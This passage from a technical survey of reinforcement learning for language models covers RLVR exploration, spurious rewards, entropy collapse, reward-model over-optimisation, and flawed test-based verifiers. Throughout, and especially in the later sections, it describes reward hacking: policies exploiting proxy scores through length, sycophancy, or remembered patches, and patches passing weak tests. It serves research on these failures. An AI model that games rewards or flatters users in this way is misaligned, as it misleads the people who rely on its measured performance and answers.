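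DAPO discards uninformative groups and samples more to replace them. Yue and colleagues estimate that this takes three to six times as many samples per batch as other algorithms. Developers can also leave problems that the model never solves out of the dataset. Training then runs smoothly, partly because this removes the exploration problem.

RLHF doesn't have this difficulty because a reward model gives almost any two responses different scores. Even when every response in a group is poor, the policy can learn to favor the ones that score higher, although the scores may be wrong.

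The common claim therefore holds for RLVR on problems the starting model sometimes solves. The survey's description fits the remaining problems, which are the ones developers would most like the model to learn.

### New abilities or better odds?

If RLVR reinforces only responses that the model already produces, it may not teach the model to solve new problems. Yue and colleagues tested this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled responses is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 shows which problems the model can solve within a realistic number of tries.

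Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 1%. Averaged over the two problems, its pass@1 is 5.5% and its pass@256 is about 96%. If training raises A to 90% and lowers B to 0, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this when they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. The table shows percentages on the training problems and on 821 other problems from the same collection.

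| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Accuracy on the training problems more than quadrupled, but the share of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts fell by about 3 points on the training set and by 5 points on the test set. Most of the gain in test accuracy came in the first 150 steps.

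They compared other pairs of models before and after RLVR, in mathematics, programming and questions about images, and reported the same pattern. The trained model did better at small *k*, and the starting model caught up once *k* reached the tens or hundreds. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a range of about 50 programming tasks, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model 20, missing four of the 23 but solving one other.

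A high pass@k in mathematics could come from lucky guesses, since AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. So Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The starting model had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K and 5 of 6 in AIME 2024. The programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, because a program has to pass all its tests.

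However, their claim that starting models consistently overtake trained ones is too strong for some of their own results. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with six different algorithms, all six trained models had a slightly higher pass@256 on MATH-500 than the starting model, at 96.4% to 97.4% against 96.2%. On the Omni-MATH test problems, three were slightly higher and three lower. Most of these gaps are too small to mean much. The GRPO run suggests that the narrowing is slight at first and grows with further training.

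In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia reached the opposite conclusion, that RL can expand what a model can solve if training goes on long enough. Yue and colleagues had left open whether a larger training effort would produce a model that overtakes the starting model. The longest run in their table has only 450 steps, although pass@256 was still falling when it ended. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RL can expand what a model can solve, in this case when the training problems come in a planned order. A theorem about a single prompt doesn't cover the effect of that order.

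Part of the dispute is about what counts as new. A language model gives every possible response some probability, however small, so in a strict sense RL never adds a response that wasn't there. The same is true of a Go program that starts with random moves, since random play has a tiny chance of producing any brilliant game, yet we still say the program learns new skills. Whether an ability is new depends in practice on how rare the response was before training. Raising its probability from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2 makes an existing ability more reliable, but raising it from 1 in 10^12 to 1 in 2 effectively creates a new one.

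By this standard, Yue and colleagues give good evidence that the runs they studied mostly did the first. They also found that a trained model's responses were already likely under the starting model. The exception was distillation, where a model learns from the written solutions of a stronger one. A distilled model scored higher than its starting model at every *k* they tested. Those solutions include responses the model would hardly ever have sampled by itself, so it doesn't have to find them.

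### Rewards from a coin toss

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model built for mathematics, with randomly assigned rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. According to a post by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, the paper also reports gains of 16.4 points from rewarding only the answer's format and 24.6 points from rewarding incorrect answers.

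A random reward contains no information about which responses are right. In the basic policy gradient, each response is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one, so the updates cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from training with random rewards to GRPO's clipping.

Suppose clipping lets an update change a token's probability by at most 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then rise to 0.012 or fall to 0.008. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't fall below 0.72, but its upper limit would be 1.08, and since no probability can exceed 1, clipping never stops it from rising. Random updates therefore tend to make common tokens more common, which reinforces whatever the model already does most.

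One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math models is writing out the reasoning as code without running it. Random and other uninformative rewards raised the share of responses that did this from 65% to more than 90%, and in these models such responses tend to have better answers. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often gained nothing from such rewards.

Code can't be the whole explanation. Wu and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also improved with uninformative rewards on only two kinds of task, and its responses to those contained no code before or after training.

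*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, describes two rival explanations. One is contamination: the test problems were in the pretraining data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model, the gains from random rewards mostly disappeared.

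The other explanation is that strong models of any family benefit from random rewards, and that the clipping effect is too small to act as a training signal. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. The review leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

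*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds evidence that the prompt matters too. One experiment trained a version of OLMo 2 with random rewards on prompts made of randomly chosen tokens. Some runs put an instruction to solve the maths problem before the tokens, and others used the tokens alone. After 500 steps, the two sets of runs differed sharply in accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. There was no problem to solve and no information in the reward, so the difference had to come from what the instruction brought out in the model.

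Whichever explanation is right, a gain from random rewards doesn't come from successful exploration. The model couldn't have learned from the rewards which responses were better, because the rewards didn't depend on their quality. When RLVR raises a score on an older benchmark, part of the increase may have the same cause, so it would be a mistake to treat all of it as evidence that exploration has become easy. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training several model families with uninformative rewards as a control. Chandak and colleagues propose a test that takes less compute. They suggest that RL should at least beat few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples and the model's weights stay the same.

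### When the samples become too similar

RLVR can also reduce exploration during training. Researchers measure the variety of a model's output by its entropy, using the same formula that gives the information in a pass-or-fail reward. If a model can start a solution with algebra or geometry, the entropy of that choice is highest when it picks each half the time and close to zero when it picks algebra 99% of the time. Entropy collapse is a fall towards zero, after which the model's samples are nearly all alike.

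The fall in geometric solutions reinforces itself. When the model uses algebra in 99% of its solutions, 92% of groups of eight samples contain no geometric solution. Geometry receives no credit in those groups, even on a problem that only geometry can solve, while every success with algebra makes algebra more likely. Larger groups help less and less, because most of the extra samples also use algebra.

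Entropy usually falls during RLVR, and Yue and colleagues tested whether this explains the drop in pass@k. They raised the trained model's temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, until its entropy matched the starting model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's, so lower entropy explains only part of the drop. Sampling 32 responses per problem instead of 8 during training also helped a little. Adding a KL penalty left accuracy about the same and made pass@128 much worse, even though the penalty might be expected to preserve the starting model's variety.

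*Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) introduces NudgeRL, which makes sampled responses more varied by changing the prompt. For about half of the samples, it adds a short hint to the prompt, such as "Pythagorean theorem" or "Generating functions". If a solution has a probability of 0.001 without a hint and 0.02 with one, the average number of samples needed to find it drops from 1,000 to 50. A second term in the training objective then raises the probability of the successful responses without the hint, since users won't supply one.

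They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct and averaged its accuracy over five sets of maths problems.

| Method | Responses per problem | Average accuracy (%) | Tokens used (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | – | 40.2 | – |
| GRPO | 8 | 45.4 | 10.8 |
| GRPO | 16 | 47.0 | 22.0 |
| GRPO | 32 | 48.7 | 44.7 |
| GRPO | 64 | 45.1 | 87.6 |
| NudgeRL | 8 | 48.9 | 9.0 |

NudgeRL with 8 responses per problem matched GRPO with 32, using about a fifth of the tokens and a third of the compute. Doubling GRPO's responses to 64 made its result worse, so generating more responses is not a reliable fix on its own.

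The hints came from another language model, GPT-4o mini, so some of the exploration happened outside the model being trained. They weren't solutions, and nobody checked whether they were useful. Randomly chosen hints worked better than the ones ranked best for each problem, which supports Lee and colleagues' view that the benefit comes from variety rather than good advice.

In *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma*, Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2026) change the KL penalty instead. An ordinary penalty limits exploration because it acts on the model's responses. Their method, ERPO, penalises changes in the probability the model assigns to the prompt text. This still limits how far the model drifts but puts no direct pressure on its responses. ERPO also gives more weight to prompts that the reference policy finds typical.

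They tested it on six sets of maths problems at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5 and averaged the results. Pass@32 rose from 46.3% before RL to 57.5% with GRPO and 61.1% with ERPO. Pass@1 rose from 14.9% to 27.5% and 33.2%, respectively. GRPO's improvement in pass@32 doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, who found that starting models often catch up only at larger *k*. The average also includes high temperatures, at which Yue and colleagues' starting model became incoherent while the trained one held steady.

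The GRPO runs in this comparison kept an ordinary KL penalty, so some of ERPO's lead may come from dropping that penalty rather than adding the new one. ERPO's lead over GRPO was also larger on pass@1 (5.7 points) than on pass@32 (3.6 points). A method that mainly restored variety should gain more on pass@32, so these figures are better evidence of more reliable answers than of wider exploration.

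## Why does pushing harder on a learned reward eventually make responses worse?

RLHF rarely lacks a signal to learn from, but the signal can be wrong. Over-optimisation results from three things together: the reward is a proxy for the quality people want, the policy can produce responses that the proxy overrates, and the reward model's training data becomes less relevant as the policy changes, since people usually compared responses from the model as it was before RL. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the resulting error "decision-dependent", because the optimisation determines where the reward model has to extrapolate. A reward model can therefore be accurate on average over the comparisons people made and still be a poor target for training.

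### Charging the policy for moving away

The usual defence is the KL penalty. If *r̂*(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's score, the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is 0 when the policy equals the reference policy, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. It is measured in nats. If every response the policy gives is ten times as likely as under the reference policy, the divergence is 2.3 nats, the natural logarithm of 10. The coefficient β (beta) sets how much is subtracted from the reward for each nat.

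This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his course, calls the "reward-tilted reference":

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

*Z*(*x*) is the sum of the numerators over all responses, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best one, solve the formula for *r̂* and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

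$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The policy can't change the first term. The second is never positive, and it reaches 0 only when π equals π*.

Each extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds relative to another response by e^(1/β). That factor is 1.6 at β = 2 and 7.4 at β = 0.5, so a lower β means harder optimisation.

### Three possible responses

Suppose a model can answer a prompt in only three ways. Response A is vague, B is good, and C is long, confident and wrong. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.69, 0.30 and 0.01. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1, but the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 4. The table shows the best policy at several values of β. The last column shows how often the reward model correctly ranks two different responses drawn from that policy.

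| β | A | B | C | KL (nats) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 1.46 | 0.13 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.91 | 3.94 | 3.71 | −0.84 | 2% |

At β = 2, optimisation raises the expected true reward from 0.29 to 0.33, because B gains more probability than C. The true reward peaks slightly higher, near β = 2.3. By β = 0.5, C has most of the probability, and responses are far worse than before training even though the proxy reward is more than ten times as high.

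A developer who tested this reward model before training would find it right in 95% of comparisons. Only about 2% of random pairs from the reference policy contain C, so there are few chances to correct C's score. Once training makes C the usual response, the same reward model is wrong almost every time. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the starting model produces the overrated response 2% of the time and the reward still correlates with quality before optimisation.

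A low β does no harm by itself. If the reward model correctly scored C at −1, the expected true reward at β = 0.5 would be 0.76.

### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring this effect with people would take very many judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They called it the gold reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for its responses.

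They optimised in two ways. One was RL with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, which doesn't change the weights. The model writes *n* responses, and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The standard formula for its KL divergence from the original policy is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which gives about 5.9 nats for 1,000 responses and 10 nats for 60,000.

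In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a'-b'\log d).$$

The coefficients *a* and *a*′ describe the early gain, and *b* and *b*′ the harm that builds up later. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and falls back to 0 at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. The RL curve peaks at *d* = e^(*a*′/*b*′ − 1) and falls back to 0 at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

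Larger proxy reward models did better, and their coefficients changed smoothly with size. More comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies hardly beat chance. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more, since its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. In these experiments, whether a policy found the proxy's errors therefore depended on how far optimisation moved it, and its size made little difference. Over-optimisation also occurred with best-of-*n* sampling, which doesn't train the policy, so policy gradients aren't the cause.

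### Why ordinary noise isn't enough

One might expect random errors in the scores to explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that they don't. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score *X* plus independent noise *Z*, and both follow normal distributions with mean 0. Among responses with a proxy score of *s*, the average gold score is

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=s]=s\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

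If the noise varies as much as the quality does, half of every gain in proxy score is a real improvement in quality and the other half is noise. A higher proxy score still means a better response on average, and the gold score never falls.

Response quality can fall while the learned reward rises only if the relation between the two changes during optimization. The researchers mainly suspect that a feature such as length causes this change. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may score length itself, and the policy can then write answers longer than any in the data, where extra length may no longer improve quality.

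*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) stresses that true reward doesn't have to rise and then fall when the proxy is imperfect. It cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true reward can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. In the example with three responses, if the reward model gave C a score of 0.5, it would still overrate C by 1.5 points, but B would have the highest score and expected true reward would keep rising as β fell. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, therefore overstates the case when it calls over-optimisation "a structural guarantee" for rewards that compress complicated goals into a score, because the outcome depends on which responses the errors favour.

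Even the milder error could slow training. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), the policy may stall near a bad response on the way to the best one if the bad response's score lies between the policy's current average and the best response's score. A score of 0.5 would put C in that range.

### How the 2022 curves have held up

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality in DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model. The RL formula fitted quality, as judged by GPT-4's preferences, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in *d* fitted about as well as the RL formula, so the evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for the formula's logarithm.

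The 2022 experiments left a gap on the amount of preference data: more was better, but no simple rule described by how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K* nats, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}.$$

The derivation treats the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution. A KL budget of *K* nats limits how strongly the policy can favor the best draws. The data set a second limit, because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses and can't identify a good response outside that set. The smaller of the two limits applies. The data limit grows with the square root of log *M*, so going from 1,000 comparisons to a million, which doubles log *M*, raises it by only about 41%. Ten times as much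 data justifies a KL budget about 2.3 nats larger.

The experiments used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gold score, compared with 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M*. Diminishing returns are therefore well supported, but their exact form is less certain, because log *M* explained 99.0% and, with noisy labels, fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(log *M*) did.

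Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model rather than training a policy. The 2022 study found that RL uses far more KL than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, so a KL budget in nats doesn't carry over from one to the other.

Their proof uses an ideal proxy that scores each response by its expected true reward, given the data. Under the proof's assumptions, optimising this proxy never lowers true reward on average, however little data there is, and the gain eventually levels off. Scarce data does harm when the reward model gives unfamiliar responses scores that the data don't justify, as it did with C.

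### Long answers and agreeable answers

Length bias is one of the most commonly reported forms of over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues mention that, in other experiments in the InstructGPT setting, optimised policies wrote very long answers even when short ones would have been better. In the 2024 study of DPO-type methods, correcting for length didn't cure over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models and models with a smaller KL budget relied more on length, which suggests that length is an easy feature to learn.

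Another form is sycophancy, where a model agrees with users or flatters them instead of being accurate. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists it with verbosity and made-up reasoning as ways in which proxy and true reward diverge. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem.

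Experiments with a gold reward model probably understate the whole problem, because they measure only how far the proxy departs from the labels. The labels themselves can differ from what people actually want. For example, if people prefer to hear that they are right, even a reward model that predicts their comparisons perfectly will reward sycophantic agreement, and more data of the same kind won't help. The 2022 study lists this gap as its main limitation, and cites a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball.

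### Penalties, ensembles and fresh comparisons

The KL penalty works in the three-response example if β is about 2, but a developer who can't see the true rewards doesn't know that. An early solution was to choose a target KL and let a controller adjust β. In the version Lambert describes, β grows by up to 2% per update while the policy is farther from the reference policy than the target, and shrinks by up to 2% while it is closer. This keeps the distance near the target, but someone still has to choose the target.

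In the 2022 experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. At any given KL, a policy trained with the penalty was no better than one trained without it, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. Stopping early avoids the bad responses, but it also gives up any further improvement.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues try to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate without keeping it close to the starting policy (*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). They penalise the size of the policy gradient, which steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change to a response changes its score a lot. With GPT as the judge, their method won more comparisons than a KL penalty did. Their theory assumes continuous actions, whereas text is made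 of discrete tokens, and it doesn't rule out broad regions where the reward model is wrong throughout.

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. If the models make different mistakes, C might get 4 from one and −1 from another. Averaging gives C 1.5, still above B's score of 1, but using the lowest score gives it −1 and ranks it below B. If all the models overrate C, neither method helps.

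A third remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes, which Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested together with ensembles in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). In the example, C appears in about 2% of random pairs from the reference policy but in 46% of pairs from the policy at β = 1, so a second round of comparisons would quickly reveal the error. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues' RL curve implies that splitting the same distance *d* into *k* rounds adds *b*′*d* log *k* to the gold score, so each additional round adds less than the one before.

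Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of 1,000 prompts each, using a policy with 410 million parameters, reward models with 70 or 160 million, and a gold reward model with 7 billion. After one round, the gold score collapsed and turned negative once the KL passed about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high KL. Most methods improved little after the third round, and every version still over-optimised slightly.

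Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but this also gave it up to four times as much data. Training it on only the newest 1,000 comparisons is a fairer test of fresh data, and this also worked much better than a single round. Part of the benefit therefore came from comparing newer responses, not just from comparing more of them.

The experiments also showed that over-optimisation is hard to undo. The most reliable approach was to start each round from the supervised model. When the researchers continued from the latest policy, its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even with a newer reward model. By then the policy's responses had become less varied, which leaves little for a corrected reward to reinforce.

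When the reward models were small, averaging those from all rounds gave no significant advantage over using the latest one. With larger reward models, both averaging and taking the lowest score came close to the results from pooled data. Even the larger models are tiny by current standards, so the ranking of the methods could change again at larger sizes.

### When a few errors are enormous

The KL penalty can fail completely if some scores are wrong by a very large amount. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

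Suppose that, under the reference policy, the chance of a score above *t* is 1/*t*² for large *t*, so one response in a million scores above 1,000. A policy that gives such responses 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average reward by about 10 points or more. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.08 nats. Raising the frequency of scores above a million to 1 in 100,000 also adds about 10 points or more, with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. In both cases, at least 99% of responses are the same as before, so average quality hardly changes. If scores instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, giving responses that score above 1,000 in 1% of cases would require a divergence of about 5,000 nats.

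The formula for the best policy fails as well. With a heavy-tailed reward, *Z*(*x*) is infinite for every β, so no best policy exists and some other policy always does better on the penalised objective. (A real model has a length limit and so a finite number of possible responses, but its rewards can still behave this way over the range that matters.)

Kwa and colleagues proved that true reward grows without limit as β falls if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit. Independence matters because light tails alone don't prevent collapse. In the three-response example, the errors are bounded and therefore light-tailed, yet true reward collapses because the largest error belongs to the worst response. The researchers acknowledge that errors in real reward models probably aren't independent of quality.

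The paper tested for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Most of the tests, on random tokens and on ordinary model output, were consistent with light tails, and one was ambiguous. A search for token sequences with unusually high scores found none that would help much. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would have increased the KL divergence by more than 13 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02. Current reward models may therefore be safe from this failure, though two models are too few to be sure. The theorem shows only that bad policies with a low KL exist, not that training will find them. A reward with an upper limit would prevent the problem.

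Another option is a different penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use Rényi divergence, which charges more for making very rare responses common. Its order-2 version is

$$D_2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while this formula averages the ratio itself. The policy that raised one-in-a-million responses to 1% has a ratio of 10,000 on those responses, so its penalty is 4.6 nats under this formula, compared with 0.08 under KL. Zhang and colleagues prove that this kind of penalty limits the reward a policy can gain from many heavy-tailed distributions, though not from power laws like the 1/*t*² in this example. In their experiments, it also kept proxy and gold rewards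 closer together than KL did. The penalty can't correct a moderate error on a fairly common response, which is the kind of error that length bias and sycophancy produce.

### Game scores and a boat race

Classical RL on a game score usually lacks two of the three causes. If the aim is to get a high score, the score isn't a proxy for anything. It is also exact even in states no one has reached before, so it doesn't become less accurate as the policy improves. An Atari program can therefore train for millions of games without a KL penalty to keep it near its starting policy. That policy pressed buttons at random, so there is no reason to stay near it.

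This no longer holds when the designer wants something other than the score. In 2016, Clark and Amodei trained a program to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. They wanted it to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished, yet it scored higher than human players did on average.

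The game's score was accurate throughout, even in the lagoon, but it did not measure whether the boat finished the race. A large reward for crossing the finish line might have helped, but more data about the score would not have. Anyone watching the boat could see what had gone wrong. Errors in a learned reward are harder to spot because they are spread over responses that nobody has compared, and a long, confident answer can look like success to the people checking it.

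## Does an automatic check remove the problem?

A reward model's scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from the responses people compared. A program that checks whether a number equals 77 applies the same rule throughout training, and no unusual response can make it accept 78. This fits Lambert's view that models are robust to over-optimisation in maths and code, but he states that view only in a parenthesis in the chapter *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* and gives no evidence for it there.

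### Why many developers drop the KL penalty

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced Dr. GRPO, explains why a rule-based verifier can make the KL penalty unnecessary. The penalty keeps the policy in the region where a reward model is accurate, but a rule-based verifier's accuracy isn't limited to such a region. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and compute that the reference policy needs. *DAPO* (2025) adds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning can move far from its starting point, so restricting that distance makes little sense.

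DAPO trained Qwen2.5-32B without the penalty, and the model reached 50% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek's method had reached 47% from the same starting model, with twice as many training steps. DAPO tested other changes one at a time but not the removal of the penalty, so the result shows that long training can work without the penalty but doesn't show that removing it helped.

Some recipes keep a small penalty for moving away from the reference policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses a coefficient of β = 0.001, so a policy that moves 100 nats away loses only 0.1 points of reward.

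The penalty has a different effect if the verifier makes mistakes. Let *G* be the correct responses to a prompt and *H* the wrong ones that the verifier accepts. With a reward of 0 or 1, the reward-tilted formula multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, so the best policy under the penalty keeps the original ratio between them:

$$\frac{\pi^*(H\mid x)}{\pi^*(G\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(H\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(G\mid x)}.$$

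Suppose the starting model answers correctly 10% of the time and gives a wrong answer that the verifier accepts 1% of the time. At β = 0.1, the best policy passes almost every time, with about 91% correct answers and 9% wrong ones. Wrong answers that pass become nine times as common, but correct answers still outnumber them ten to one. Without the penalty, every policy that always passes is equally good, including one that gives only wrong answers. The penalty can't correct the verifier's errors, but it is the only term in the objective that favours the starting model's ratio of correct to wrong answers among those that pass.

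So the case for dropping the penalty depends on the verifier being right. Even a verifier with a fixed rule can reject correct answers, accept wrong ones, or check something narrower than what the developer wanted.

### Correct answers that fail

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of a bug and writes a patch without seeing the tests. Developers mainly use the set to compare models, but it relies on the same kind of unit tests as RLVR.

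OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one set of tests imported a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so a working patch that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered functions that the description left out, and the remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

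The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set because the audit selected hard problems. The 82 or so flawed problems make up about 16% of all 500, which is a lower limit because nobody audited the rest in this way. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) covers the whole set and flags problems whose tests demand more than the description does. It flags 13% of the problems that should take a person less than 15 minutes, 25% of those that should take up to an hour, and 58% of the longer ones. Among the under-15-minute problems, the 30 best public submissions solved an average of 41% of the flagged ones and 93% of the others, so problems look hard partly because of their tests.

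If tests that reject some working solutions supply the reward, training discourages those solutions. Suppose three of eight responses are correct but the verifier accepts only two. The third gets an advantage of −0.25, the same as the five wrong ones. A model can also earn reward by remembering the original patch. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning drew on release notes that mentioned a parameter the tests required.

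Rejecting correct answers can harm training, even though it makes the measured reward too low and so doesn't produce over-optimisation, in which reward rises while quality falls. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on GSM8K in which randomly rejecting correct answers did more damage than randomly accepting wrong ones.

One remedy is to use answers that a program can easily read. DAPO used a language model to rewrite problems so that every answer was a whole number. If the original answer had the form (*a* + √*b*)/*c*, the new question asked for *a* + *b* + *c*. This avoids disputes about notation but lets a few wrong answers through, because different answers can have the same sum. For example, (1 + √5)/2 and (2 + √3)/3 both become 8. The recipe with the small KL penalty instead has a language model recheck a random tenth of rejected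 answers to estimate how often the rule is wrong.

### Wrong answers that pass

Tests can also be too weak. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for about half the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the top 30 agents' patches that had passed the old tests. The best agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

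Stronger tests can reject good patches if they depend on details of the original patch. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues found new tests with this flaw in 53 of the 500 problems and revised or removed them before the main evaluation.

These audits examine the tests but not what a model learns from them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studies that question on MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks. A 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on 250 tasks in two versions of the same setup. The reward came from the original tests, about three per task, in one version and from a separate suite of about 105 tests per task in the other. Both versions used GRPO without a KL penalty and ran for 400 steps with five random seeds.

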